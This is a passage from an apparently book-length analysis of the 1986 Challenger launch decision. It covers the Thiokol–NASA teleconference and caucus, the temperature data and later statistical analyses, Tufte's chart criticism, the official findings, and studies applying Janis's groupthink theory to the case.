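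Reinartz added that he had understood the motor to be qualified from 40 to 90°F, which did not fit a 53°F limit. When he asked George Hardy for his view, Hardy agreed with Mulloy's assessment but said he would not recommend launching over Thiokol's objection. Thiokol's managers therefore knew they could stop the launch. When William Rogers, the Commission's chairman, asked Mason whether he had realized he and his colleagues were in effect making the decision, Mason said yes.

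The witnesses remembered the tone of these exchanges, and their effect, quite differently:

| Point in dispute | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy's word "appalled" | Boisjoly, McDonald, Lund and Mason heard it as his view of the recommendation. | Hardy said he was "somewhat appalled" at how Thiokol interpreted some of its data. |
| Mulloy's remark about waiting until April | McDonald recalled Mulloy asking when NASA would ever fly under such a limit, and took this as pressure. | Mulloy said he might have used some of those words to question the logic of a new limit, and doubted that anyone outside Kennedy heard them. |
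| McDonald's comment that the secondary ring was in a better position to seal | McDonald meant that cold hurt both rings, and the primary more. He was not supporting the launch. | Mulloy, Hardy and Mason treated it as a point in favour of launching. |
| Why Thiokol reconsidered | Lund said Marshall had rejected his reasoning and asked him to consider other arguments. | Mulloy denied directing Thiokol to do so. Mason named McDonald's comment as the main trigger. |
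| Pressure | McDonald and Boisjoly felt it in the demand to show that the motor would fail. | Mason thought the questioning was within the normal range, and Hardy said nobody was stopped from speaking. |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Hardy may have meant to criticize an interpretation while Lund heard a senior customer condemn his advice. McDonald's comment is harder to settle because it supported both sides. The leak check left the secondary ring in the correct position but pushed the primary to the wrong side of its groove. According to Mulloy, McDonald made the comment just as Thiokol was about to leave the teleconference, when an argument for launching would have been most useful to people looking for one.

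### The caucus in Utah

At about 10:30 Thiokol asked for five minutes of private discussion. Most witnesses said Kilminster made the request. The people in Utah muted their line for about half an hour.

According to Boisjoly, Mason opened by saying that they had to make a management decision. The discussion then centered on two arguments. The first was the old one about erosion margin, which the managers now based on 51-C. They estimated that the primary ring could withstand about three times the 0.038 inch of erosion on that flight. The margin would have been smaller if they had used STS-2, which flew in warmer weather but had deeper erosion. The cut-ring tests had also used joints that did not move, as Mason acknowledged when Feynman asked. The second argument, from Mulloy, was that the secondary ring would seal if the primary did not.

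Thompson got up, walked to the managers' end of the table and sketched the joint again on a pad. He stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly then laid out his photographs of the blackened grease from the two flights and said that they should not ignore physical evidence. He also stopped when he felt nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, no engineer spoke in favour of launching before or after these appeals.

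Mason concluded that the group was not going to agree and asked the three vice presidents, Kilminster, Wiggins and Lund, for their views. Lund, who had presented the advice against launching, appeared reluctant to abandon it. Mason asked him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. All four then supported the launch.

Mason told the Commission on 25 February that he had meant the remark as a call for judgment, not an order, because nobody could calculate how much the cold would delay the O-ring's sealing. Rogers asked whether the remark had pressured a subordinate to change his mind. "Well, I hope not, but it could be interpreted that way," Mason said.

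Mason had not polled the engineers, explaining that they had all made their opinions clear already. When Rogers asked which of them had changed their minds, Mason said he had felt that William Macbeth and Jack Kapp were supportive and that Brian Russell was neutral. He conceded that nobody had announced a change of mind. Boisjoly and Thompson were the outspoken opponents. Mason had earlier told the Commission that these two knew more about the seals than anyone else at the company, but now he said that Kapp knew as much. Mason's account and Boisjoly's can both be true if several engineers said little, but then Mason was taking their silence as support.

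Other answers showed how narrow the managers' question had become. Mason said they had considered whether the motor could fly with O-rings at the predicted 29°F but had not looked for a temperature that would be too cold. Arthur Walker, a physicist on the Commission, asked whether 28°F would have made a difference, and Mason could not give a threshold. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general, asked why they could not have waited a day. Mason said they would have gained no more information, and Kutyna replied that it would have been warmer.

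### The burden of proof

Rogers asked Lund how changing his hat could have changed his mind. Lund answered that Thiokol had always had to defend its hardware to Marshall and show that it was ready to fly. That evening the roles had switched: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." The engineers had tried to prove that the motor would not work, and had failed. Lund said he had not recognized the reversal until several days later.

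McDonald and Boisjoly separately described the same thing as Lund. McDonald had attended many readiness reviews at which Marshall questioned him closely about very minor defects, which he thought was right. This time he faced the opposite demand. The agreement between the three accounts is weaker evidence because all three men testified on the same day, after weeks of public discussion. Still, Lund's account does him little credit, and he had an obvious interest in saying instead that he had freely judged the launch to be safe.

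Feynman pointed out why the engineers could not have met the standard. The two boosters had six field joints, and five of them did not fail on the flight. If Boisjoly had somehow proved that the cold would make the joints fail, the launch would have shown him to be wrong about five of the six. He could only show that the cold might make a joint capable of failing. That uncertainty was usually enough to stop a launch, because those in favour of launching had not proved that it was safe, but under the rule that Lund described it counted in favour of flying.

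Marshall's witnesses did not accept this description. Hardy called the conference a full discussion, much like those on many earlier readiness issues. But Mason, who otherwise tended to play down the pressure, could not recall an earlier time when Thiokol had advised against a launch and NASA had wanted to go ahead.

### What happened at Kennedy and Huntsville during the caucus

With the line muted, McDonald argued with Mulloy and Reinartz about the 40°F limit. He did not believe that every part of the motor had been shown to work even at 40°F, and he could not see how NASA would accept a recommendation to launch below it. Mulloy replied that 40°F referred to the average temperature of the propellant, which was predicted to be 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine" because the propellant was so massive and insulated so well that several hours at 100 below zero would lower its average temperature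 by only a few degrees, while the joints on the outside would freeze.

Kilminster's later answers supported McDonald on the underlying fact. Thiokol had relied on a military specification that rated the rubber as usable from −30 to 500°F, but the specification covered only the material, not its use in a moving joint. Thiokol had not tested the full joint with the O-rings below 47°F.

McDonald also suggested waiting until late afternoon, when he expected temperatures of 48 to 50°F. His NASA colleagues told him they had already rejected a delay until then because of weather or visibility at an emergency landing site across the Atlantic.

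In Huntsville, Hardy discussed the data in small groups with several of his main advisers and testified that he found no disagreement among them. Other Marshall engineers had doubts, though the Commission's findings refer to them only as "at least some of the Marshall engineers." One of them, Ben Powers, who worked on structures and propulsion, later told investigators that he had agreed with Thiokol and had said so to his superiors in the room, but he did not say it on the teleconference. As a result, Thiokol's engineers in Utah never learned that anyone at Marshall shared their view.

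### Kilminster's new recommendation and the signed fax

Thiokol came back on the line at about 11 p.m. Kilminster read a new rationale from handwritten notes, and faxed a signed version about 45 minutes later. Its argument ran in this order:

1. The O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on 51-C. (Kilminster later said that the figure should have been 25.)
2. The temperature data were not conclusive for predicting blow-by.
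3. Colder rings would be harder and take longer to seat, and more gas might pass the primary before it sealed.
4. A ring could withstand three times the erosion seen on 51-C.
5. If the primary did not seat, the secondary would.
6. Thiokol recommended launching, and the motors would "not be significantly different" from those of 51-C.

The first three points are close to what Boisjoly had argued. The data had not changed during the caucus, and McDonald heard nothing he recognized as new. The lack of conclusive data had been a reason not to launch below 53°F, but managers took it as permission to do so. The closing comparison was with the flight that had first worried the engineers.

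When Reinartz asked whether anyone had a different position or further comments, nobody answered. Boisjoly was in the room in Utah but did not speak. He believed management had the right to hear an engineer and then decide, and he felt he had done everything he could. Mulloy and Hardy could not hear the caucus, and both testified that they did not know how it had gone. They took the silence on the open line to mean that Thiokol had settled its differences.

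Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. McDonald, the senior Thiokol representative at the launch site, expected to be the one to sign it, but he told Mulloy that he would not and that the signature had to come from Utah. McDonald insisted afterwards that nobody had overruled him and that he had chosen not to sign because he had asked for an engineering decision. Mulloy said he knew of no request for McDonald's signature, since Kilminster signed all flight readiness papers. The two men also differed over how unusual the fax was. McDonald recalled that Thiokol normally gave its approval orally once the formal reviews had ended.

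While they waited for the fax, McDonald gave the NASA managers three reasons to cancel: the O-rings, ice on the pad and a storm at sea that was driving the booster recovery ships towards shore. He thought any one of them might be arguable, but together they were more than enough. He added that if anything went wrong, he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why they had launched outside the motor's qualification. The managers told him these matters were not his concern and that they would pass them on in an advisory capacity.

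### What reached the people who decided

At about 11:30 p.m. Mulloy and Reinartz called Aldrich and told him about the recovery ships and the likely loss of the boosters' parachutes and nose sections, worth about a million dollars. Aldrich asked whether the program could afford it, and chose to proceed. They also discussed the ice briefly but did not mention the O-rings. McDonald walked in with the fax partway through the call and assumed they had already covered his first concern.

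Mulloy later gave his reasons. Thiokol's doubt concerned one element of the shuttle, the level responsible for that element had resolved it, and no waiver was needed. He also said that it violated no launch commit criterion, one of the written conditions for launch. Weather in the recovery area did have a criterion, though only an advisory one, and that was why he called. So a threat to some parachutes went up to Level II because somebody had once written a rule about it, while a threat to the crew stayed at Level III. (There was in fact a general limit of 31°F for the air temperature, and the forecast under discussion was 26°F. The delay the next morning took the actual figure above the limit.)

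Aldrich thought the rules clearly required projects to bring critical problems to him, so he could only conclude that Marshall's booster managers had not believed this one was critical. Kutyna told Mulloy that if he had argued with Boeing for two hours about whether a wing would fall off, he would at least tell the pilot. Mulloy answered that he had told Reinartz and Lucas.

Lucas heard at about 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had first recommended against launching below 53°F, that experts on both sides had discussed the issue thoroughly, and that they now agreed. He saw Kilminster's signature and considered the matter closed. He later said he would have objected if he had known that almost all of Thiokol's engineers were opposed.

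The fax he received presented a disputed decision as a unanimous recommendation. Moore and Aldrich were not told even that much, and neither was Gene Thomas, the launch director, who testified that he would not have launched if he had known of the 53°F recommendation.

Between 7 and 9 a.m. a team inspecting the pad for ice measured surface temperatures of about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. There was no criterion for surface temperature, so the readings did not worry the team, and it did not report them.

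At 9 a.m. the Mission Management Team met to discuss the ice. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, had never seen a launch in such conditions and feared that loose ice might strike the vehicle. Its representative, Robert Glaysher, said Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. Aldrich took this as withholding unqualified approval, not as a demand to stop, and NASA's own engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter. The Commission judged Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also thought NASA had again seemed to ask a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, but this meeting took place at a higher level, about a different problem and mostly among different people, so Mulloy and Hardy were not alone in reversing the burden of proof.

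### What the temperature data showed

Mason shared Mulloy's view that damage on warm flights counted against temperature as the cause.

Plotted alone, the seven earlier flights with field-joint damage seem to support them. The flights are spread between 53 and 75°F with no obvious pattern, and the two with damage in more than one field joint were the coldest and the warmest.

All 16 flights that returned with undamaged field joints were at 66°F or above. Adding them to the plot shows that the four coldest flights all had damage, compared with only three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters NASA recovered. If temperature had made no difference, the seven damaged flights would have included all four of the coldest by chance only about once in 250 times.

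That calculation somewhat overstates the case, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. All four cold flights also took place after NASA had raised the leak-check pressure to 200 psi, which itself made erosion more likely. But the pattern holds among the 15 flights after that change. Damage occurred on all four cold flights and on two of the 11 warm ones, a split that would occur by chance about once in 90 times.

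Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what a statistician could have predicted before the launch. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event varies with a condition such as temperature. If *p* is the chance of damage to any one of the six primary field-joint rings, and *t* is the temperature in °F, their fitted equation was:

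log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156*t*

This gives a *p* of about 0.14 at 60°F, or roughly one damaged ring per flight, and 0.82 at 31°F, or about five damaged rings out of six.

A damaged ring did not usually lead to disaster, because gas also had to get past the primary ring, erode the secondary and then break through it. Dalal et al. estimated the probability of each step and multiplied the probabilities together. They put the risk of catastrophic failure at at least 13 percent at 31°F, compared with about 2 percent at 60°F.

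The estimate is rough because it extrapolates 22 degrees below the coldest flight in the data, which was at 53°F, and because few flights provided evidence about the later steps. Even so, it shows the engineers' difficulty. On the best analysis of the available data, waiting for warmer weather would have cut the danger by a factor of about six, but the crew would still most likely have returned safely from a launch at 31°F.

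### Tufte's criticism and the engineers' reply

In *Visual Explanations* (1997), Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the Thiokol engineers' charts. He argued that the engineers had reached the right conclusion but failed to show the evidence for it. They listed damage on some charts and temperatures on others, gave temperatures for only two flights, and left out the flights without damage. They also referred to the same rockets by different names. Tufte drew the graph he thought they should have made, which plotted an index of O-ring damage on every flight against temperature, with the forecast for *Challenger* far to the left of all the points. He believed nobody who saw it would have dared to launch.

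Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and two colleagues (2002) replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* that Tufte had misunderstood both the argument and the situation. His graph required temperatures for all the earlier flights, which the engineers did not have. His index combined erosion with blow-by, but the engineers feared that a cold ring would seal too late, and blow-by was the relevant evidence for that. Robison and his colleagues also objected that he had plotted O-ring and air temperatures on the same axis. They considered it unfair to blame the engineers for failing to persuade managers who had received a clear recommendation and the reasons for it.

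The reply to Tufte is convincing about what the engineers could have done that evening. They had a few hours, and their argument was about how the seal worked, which a graph of past damage would have supported only indirectly. But Boisjoly was a party to the dispute, and the reply does not refute Tufte's basic point. Boisjoly and Thompson could not overcome the objection that blow-by had also happened on a warm day, and the temperatures of the undamaged flights were the best answer to it. Thiokol and Marshall had had a year since 51-C to collect those temperatures.

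The graph might not have stopped the launch. Lund said he was looking for proof that the motor would fail. The graph could have shown that damage was more likely in the cold, but the managers already partly accepted this. Kilminster conceded in his fax that more gas might pass the primary ring. They went ahead because they believed the joint could tolerate the damage.

### The official findings

The Commission drew four findings from its review of the decision-making process:

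1. The decision-making process had a serious flaw. A well-run system would have flagged the growing doubts about the joint, and if the readiness reviews had clearly stated the views of most Thiokol engineers and some at Marshall, the launch might not have happened when it did.
2. NASA had waived launch constraints at the expense of safety, and no system obliged every level of management to consider them.
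3. Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves.
4. Thiokol's management reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

The fourth finding is the only one that attributes a motive, and it goes further than the testimony. Mason denied that cost had any influence and said the caucus had not discussed the schedule, though he admitted that Thiokol took pride in never having held up a launch. McDonald mentioned that he had been at Marshall earlier that week to negotiate a later contract, but no witness connected those talks with the decision. Lund's account supports the narrower claim that Marshall's objections led him to drop his recommendation against launching.

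The first three findings treat the accident chiefly as a failure to communicate. The Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the people in charge would have launched if they had known all the facts. The House Committee on Science and Technology reviewed the same evidence in *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (October 1986) and instead named the fundamental problem as "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by senior people at NASA and its contractors. In its view, information about the faulty joint had been widely available, and managers at every level of the program had received some of it.

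The committee's point is hard to dismiss for the years before the launch, since officials at headquarters heard a detailed briefing on the joint in August 1985 and let the flights continue. It fits the last night less well, because Aldrich and Moore never heard the specific warning about cold. But Mulloy and Hardy heard it for about two hours from the engineers who knew the joint best. They understood the argument well enough to answer it point by point and still judged that the seal would hold.

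## The groupthink explanation, 1972–1998

Irving Janis published his theory of groupthink 14 years before the *Challenger* accident. He wanted to know how intelligent, well-informed people could agree on a badly flawed plan. He started with the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba that President John F. Kennedy and his advisers had approved.

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), Janis compared the Bay of Pigs with three other American decisions that ended badly: putting training ahead of defence at Pearl Harbor in 1941, sending troops into North Korea in 1950, and escalating the Vietnam War. He contrasted these with two decisions he thought leaders had made well, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the response to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. He added the Watergate cover-up in an expanded 1982 edition. He wanted the word "groupthink" to recall the "doublethink" of George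 Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) quotes him as writing that "the invidiousness is intentional".

### How groupthink works

Janis traced the desire for agreement in close-knit groups to stress. With Leon Mann, he argued that a person facing a painful, high-stakes choice may escape the distress by not looking for problems, or by misreading or forgetting warnings. Members of a group can do this together, and their agreement helps them stay calm.

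Cohesion was the most important condition in Janis's model. Without it, he thought, a group might still decide badly, but for other reasons. He did not think it was enough to cause groupthink, since close-knit groups often decide better than individuals. Six other conditions made groupthink more likely:

- The group is insulated from outsiders who might see the problem differently.
- The leader promotes a preferred answer.
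- The group has no established procedure for comparing options.
- The members have similar backgrounds and beliefs.
- An outside threat puts them under stress, and they have little hope of finding a better solution than the leader's.
- Their self-esteem is temporarily low because of recent failures, a very difficult task or a choice with no morally acceptable option.

According to Janis, members under these conditions start to seek agreement for its own sake, and eight symptoms appear. Members may overestimate the group, through an illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief in its morality. They may close their minds by explaining away warnings and stereotyping their opponents. The other four symptoms push them towards uniformity: self-censorship, pressure on dissenters, an illusion of unanimity, and self-appointed "mindguards" who keep disturbing information from the group.

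These symptoms lead to seven defects in the decision. The group considers few alternatives, does not think through its objectives, ignores the risks of its preferred choice, never reconsiders the options it rejected, gathers little information, favours information that supports its choice, and makes no plan in case things go wrong.

A group that decides this way may still be lucky, so Janis claimed only that success becomes less likely. *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research by the psychologist James Esser (1998), describes a test of this claim. In 1987 Janis and two colleagues scored how American presidents and their advisers had handled 19 international crises between 1947 and 1973. The more of the seven defects they found, the worse the outcome tended to be for US interests, and the more the conflict tended to grow. This result supports the common-sense part of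 the theory, that careless decisions turn out worse, but it does not show that a desire for agreement caused the carelessness.

### Janis's remedies

Several of Janis's remedies depend on the leader, who should ask every member to voice doubts, accept criticism of his or her own judgement, and present the problem without revealing a preferred answer. At least one member should act as devil's advocate. Members should also discuss the problem with trusted colleagues outside the group, and outside experts should occasionally attend meetings and challenge what they hear. A group that faces a rival should spend time studying the rival's warnings and possible intentions.

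Other remedies change how the group is organized. Several groups can work on the same problem separately, or one group can split up under different leaders and then compare results. After reaching a preliminary agreement, members should hold a "second-chance" meeting to raise any remaining doubts.

*Why Empirical Studies of the Groupthink Model have Failed*, an undergraduate thesis (Rajakumar, 2019), describes the drawbacks of Janis's remedies. Examining every decision critically takes time that a group may not have in an emergency, and constant criticism can sour relations between members. Assigning several groups to one problem multiplies the work and leaves each group feeling less responsible for the result. Janis regarded his remedies as partial and warned that they could cause new problems.

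The *Challenger* teleconference included a rough version of the second-chance meeting. After Thiokol reversed its advice, Stanley Reinartz asked whether anyone on the line had a different position, and nobody answered. But Janis had in mind a separate meeting, and Reinartz asked late at night, at the end of a long argument, with the objectors' managers in the room.

### The case for groupthink in the launch decision

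In 1991 Esser explained the eight symptoms in a training film for managers, using the launch decision as the main example. The film's guide for trainers, *GROUPTHINK Revised Edition* (Timmons, 1991), describes the scene that illustrated each symptom. The scenes came from a television drama based on the Presidential Commission's investigation, so the dialogue is not testimony.

| Symptom | Meaning | Example from the launch decision |
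|---|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Members feel safe from failure and take large risks. | NASA's representatives cite the booster's contract specifications and its backup O-ring. |
| Belief in the group's morality | Members do not question whether their choice is right. | When an engineer calls the cold "away from goodness", a NASA executive replies that goodness is what they all want. |
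| Rationalization | Members explain away warnings. | One engineer reminds another of the shuttle's many successful flights. |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | Members see opponents as incompetent or bad. | NASA's managers see the journalists who criticize launch delays as the enemy. |
| Self-censorship | Members keep their doubts to themselves. | A NASA official asks whether anyone has a different position, and nobody speaks. |
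| Pressure on dissenters | Members treat an objection as disloyal. | A NASA official asks sarcastically whether he should wait until April to launch. |
| Mindguards | Some members keep disturbing information away from the group. | A memo from Thiokol never reaches NASA's decision-makers. |
| Illusion of unanimity | Members believe that everyone agrees. | Thiokol reverses itself and recommends launching. |

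Some of these examples are much better than others. Witnesses told the Commission about the silence on the line and the remark about April, although they disagreed over what the remark meant. The hostility to journalists is weaker evidence, because the managers set aside a warning from engineers, not reporters. Reinartz's decision not to tell Arnold Aldrich about Thiokol's objection, described in the testimony, is a better example of mindguarding than the memo.

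The case for groupthink is strongest for the half-hour caucus at Thiokol, when the advice changed without any new data, and it does not depend on finding all eight symptoms. Several of Janis's conditions were present. The muted line insulated the group, Jerald Mason steered it towards a management decision, and it was under stress because its customer had just rejected its reasoning and the launch was only hours away. Robert Lund then gave up his own recommendation, and the two most outspoken engineers fell silent.

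Groupthink would also explain why the managers reversed the advice without first answering Roger Boisjoly's argument that a cold O-ring would seal more slowly. A group that wants to agree needs only a plausible reason, and the managers had two: the margin for erosion and the backup ring. They did not look for a temperature that would be too cold, and they gave little thought to waiting a day. Both omissions are on Janis's list of defects. A desire to agree could also explain why Ben Powers, the Marshall engineer who sided with Thiokol, said nothing on the open line.

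The popular version of the story is cruder. In a Macmillan textbook chapter on group communication, a photo caption suggests that the disaster might not have happened "if the engineers at NASA had shared their concerns". The engineers who objected worked for Thiokol, and they had shared their concerns at length. A groupthink explanation has to show why their warning failed after everyone on the call had heard it.

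### Counting the evidence in the Commission's report

A researcher looking for examples of eight symptoms in a long report will probably find some. In *Groupthink and the space shuttle Challenger accident* (1989), Esser and Lindoerfer tried to reduce this problem by also counting the evidence against groupthink. They picked out every statement of testimony, fact or opinion in the Commission's report that bore on one of Janis's conditions, symptoms or defects. They coded a statement as positive if it indicated that the element was present and negative if it indicated that it was absent.

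In 1989, James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer scored 88 statements from the presidential commission's report on the accident as positive or negative instances of groupthink. They found twice as many positive instances as negative ones, or roughly 59 to 29. The ratio rose in the 24 hours before launch and then stayed high. They concluded that the results were consistent with groupthink.

The evidence behind the total varied widely between parts of the model. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues summarize the differences in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness* (1992). Esser and Lindoerfer found some evidence that the group was under high stress. They found little evidence of cohesion in the sense of members liking one another, of a leader pushing a preferred answer, or of similar backgrounds. Among the symptoms, they found evidence of invulnerability, rationalization, unanimity, pressure on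 dissenters and mindguards. The evidence was inconclusive for the other three, including self-censorship.

According to Aldag and Fuller, none of the coded statements contained any information about cohesion, which is awkward for the groupthink explanation because Janis considered cohesion essential. Esser and Lindoerfer still suspected that the group was highly cohesive. The lack of evidence may be due more to the report than to the group, because the Commission was investigating an accident and had little reason to ask the managers whether they liked each other.

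The rise in the last day is the most useful finding for supporters of the groupthink explanation. If members' desire to agree caused the reversal, signs of that desire should become more common as the decision approaches. Aldag and Fuller's simpler explanation was that any group making a decision moves towards agreement as the deadline gets closer, whether it decides well or badly.

They also quoted Esser and Lindoerfer's admission that other explanations of bad decisions might account equally well for the defects counted, and that the study had no second case to test this against. The lack of a second case is the study's main weakness. The Commission wrote its report to explain a decision it considered flawed, so it is unsurprising that most of the statements pointed to flaws. The two-to-one ratio would mean more if it could be compared with the same count for a launch that NASA had postponed,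 or for an accident with a different cause.

### Time pressure and leadership style

Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Christopher Neck based a short narrative analysis on the same report in 1991. According to Esser, they found three of Janis's conditions (cohesion, insulation and a leader who promoted a preferred answer), all eight symptoms, and five of the seven defects. The two defects they did not find were an incomplete survey of objectives and a failure to consider risks.

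They also proposed giving time pressure and leadership style larger roles in the model, as moderators that affect how strongly a group's other characteristics lead to the symptoms. For example, a cohesive, insulated group might deliberate well with a week to decide and a leader who asks for objections, but fall into groupthink late at night, with a launch the next morning and a leader who has made his own view clear.

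Moorhead, Ference and Neck derived this revision from the *Challenger* case, so its fit with the teleconference does little to support it. Evidence from other decisions supports what it says about leadership but not what it says about time pressure. Two studies of Janis's historical cases, by the psychologist Clark McCauley in 1989 and by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992, found that situational pressures, including time pressure, did not predict groupthink. McCauley counted a leader who promotes a preferred answer among the best predictors.

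Esser analysed the launch decision again in a 1995 lecture. He found all seven defects and every condition except similar backgrounds, but only five symptoms. He no longer found invulnerability, belief in the group's morality or stereotyping, though he had illustrated all three in the training film four years earlier.

All three analyses relied mainly on the same report. They agreed on rationalization, pressure on dissenters, mindguards and an illusion of unanimity, but disagreed about the other four symptoms and about whether the group was cohesive. So much disagreement over one report suggests that applying the definitions takes a lot of judgement.

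### Experiments on cohesion and leadership

Experiments avoid the problem of choosing cases after the outcome because researchers create the conditions first and then observe what happens. Esser found only 11 laboratory studies of groupthink for his review, most of them on groups of students. In the same year, Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, put the total number of empirical studies at fewer than two dozen.

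A 1977 experiment by Flowers shows the usual pattern. She gave groups of four a case about a school in crisis, with an ageing teacher, money problems and a possible strike. Some groups were friends and others were strangers. She trained some leaders to push their own solution and others to encourage discussion. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts in the case. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

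Later researchers mostly confirmed the effect of leadership. Fodor and Smith found in 1982 that groups whose leaders had a strong need for power shared less information and considered fewer options. In a 1994 study by Richardson, members of groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mentioned fewer facts. Leana's 1985 result seems especially close to the *Challenger* caucus. When directive leaders stated their preference early, groups tended to accept it, but members agreed with it less in private than members of other groups agreed with theirs.

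The evidence for cohesion was much weaker. Leana compared strangers with students who had worked together for 15 weeks and found that the strangers censored themselves more. Moorhead and Montanari (1986) also found less self-censorship in cohesive groups, although those groups discouraged dissent more. In 1994 Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. But their data suggested that cohesion might do harm in large groups held together by personal liking rather than by commitment to the task or pride in the group.

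Courtright's experiment in 1978 came closer to what Janis had predicted. He told some groups that their members had compatible attitudes, and told some to cooperate and not to examine many ideas. Groups that received both messages disagreed least, but their solutions were no worse than those of other groups. Most experimenters could likewise reduce discussion but could not show that less discussion led to bad decisions. Perhaps 20 minutes on an invented problem, with nothing at stake, does not produce the kind of stress Janis meant.

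Turner and colleagues tried to make the threat more personal. They told some groups that they would videotape them and show the tape in training classes if the group performed badly. To create cohesion, they had members discuss what they had in common and wear group labels. Each group then had to decide how to improve the output of an assembly team with a slow, ageing worker.

The groups with both high threat and high cohesion made poor decisions, as Janis would have predicted, but so did the groups with neither. Turner and colleagues had expected that threat or cohesion alone might make people try harder, while the two together would lead them to protect the group's image. In another experiment, they gave some threatened, cohesive groups a distraction that could serve as an excuse for doing badly, and these groups made better decisions than similar groups without one.

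This is the best experimental evidence for something like groupthink, but it supports a revised theory more than the original. Members of the cohesive groups reported less self-censorship, contrary to the original theory, and the combination of threat and cohesion did not produce the set of symptoms Janis described. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a shared effort to protect a favourable view of the group. That motive is at least plausible for a company that took pride in never having delayed a launch.

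The symptoms are also hard to measure. Several are private beliefs, so observers cannot see them, and members can report only their own. Richardson gave 284 people a commercial questionnaire with five questions for each symptom. Answers about the same symptom should have been consistent, but on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency, the scores for individual symptoms ranged from 0.02 to 0.46. When Esser reanalysed the data, he found three underlying factors instead of eight. If people cannot tell these symptoms apart in a questionnaire, researchers are unlikely to separate them reliably in the transcript of an inquiry.

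### The objection to studying fiascoes

Aldag and Fuller argued in 1993 that early support for groupthink had come almost entirely from looking back at a few decisions, most of them disasters. A researcher who already knows that a decision was wrong may interpret the group's confidence as an illusion of invulnerability and its agreement as an illusion of unanimity. Starting with disasters also leaves out confident, cohesive groups whose decisions turned out well. Without those groups for comparison, nobody can tell whether the symptoms make failure more likely or are simply common in groups.

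Aldag and Fuller also objected that the theory assumes too much about why people meet. A group may need to find the best answer, but it may also need its members to accept the decision and carry it out. Some agreement-seeking is therefore useful, and an outsider may mistake it for a defect. They proposed a broader model of group problem-solving that would cover ordinary decisions and not treat agreement as a symptom.

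The theory's defenders could answer part of this. Janis had included two successful decisions from the start, and other researchers added more. Neck and Moorhead studied the jury in the drug trafficking trial of the carmaker John DeLorean. They found five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink but none of its symptoms, which they attributed mainly to the jury's methodical procedure. In *Letterman or Leno*, Neck compared two successive decisions about *The Tonight Show* by the same executives at the television network NBC, and judged only one defective. He attributed the defective decision to the group's isolation from qualified experts and to leaders who stated their preference and did not encourage other opinions. Comparing two decisions by the same group is a better design than studying a single fiasco, though the researcher still knows how each decision turned out.

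Tetlock and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, covering ten historical decisions. Using accounts by historians and other writers, they rated how well a fixed set of statements described each group, then compared the ratings with the profile of an ideal case of groupthink. The results matched Janis's classification of all seven of his own cases. But they did not find groupthink in the failed attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980, so a bad outcome was not enough for a decision to be classified as groupthink under this method. An earlier and more casual study had reported all eight symptoms in the same case.

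Tetlock and colleagues' statistical analysis supported only part of Janis's causal chain. Faults in structure and procedure were strongly linked to the desire for agreement, which led to the symptoms of groupthink and then to defects in decision-making. Cohesion and stress were only weakly linked to the desire for agreement, and they suggested dropping both from the model. McCauley had reached a similar view of cohesion. All eight decisions he examined involved cohesive groups, including the two without groupthink, so cohesion could not explain the difference.

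The remaining dispute is about how much of the model a case must show to count as groupthink. Aldag and Fuller wanted to see all of it, and by that standard the theory fails in almost every case. Esser and Lindoerfer had taken a looser view in 1989, arguing that groupthink is like a medical syndrome, which doctors can recognize from an overall pattern even if some signs are missing. Esser added that some symptoms do not apply in every situation, since a group with no opponents, for example, has nobody to stereotype.

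The comparison with a syndrome is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. A doctor can usually confirm a syndrome with an independent test or follow many patients, while an analyst of *Challenger* has only one case and no such test. Unless researchers decide beforehand which symptoms matter and how many are enough, almost any bad group decision can qualify as groupthink.

Turner and Pratkanis found no published support for the strict version of the theory, in which groupthink occurs only when every condition is present, or for an additive version, in which it gets worse with each extra condition. They thought the evidence better fitted a looser version, in which the result depends on the particular combination of conditions. Reviewers drew different conclusions from this evidence. By 1998, Aldag and Fuller wanted to abandon the model. Others wanted to rebuild it, and Esser thought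 it was too early to judge.

Some of those who wanted to rebuild the groupthink theory redefined cohesion. In a study of Watergate, the psychologist Bertram Raven had found that President Richard Nixon's aides often disliked one another but badly wanted to belong to the group and were loyal to Nixon. Paul 't Hart, who studied the Iran–Contra affair of the 1980s, described officials complying in advance with what they thought President Ronald Reagan wanted. McCauley distinguished members who come to believe the group's view from those who go along with it in public but still doubt it. He thought both the Bay of Pigs and the escalation in Vietnam involved some outward compliance.

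These revisions make the theory easier to apply to Thiokol, where nobody has shown that the managers and engineers were especially close. The revised theory requires only that Lund believed his superior, Mason, and Thiokol's customer, NASA, both wanted him to change his recommendation, whether or not he felt close to either.

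## Vaughan's explanation, 1986–1996

The groupthink studies concentrated on how people behaved in the last day before the launch. Diane Vaughan, a sociologist at Boston College, spent almost ten years studying how the same managers and engineers had earlier come to believe that a joint with damaged O-rings was safe to fly. Part of her answer had already appeared in an appendix to the Presidential Commission's report and in an article on management.

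### Feynman, and Starbuck and Milliken, on past success

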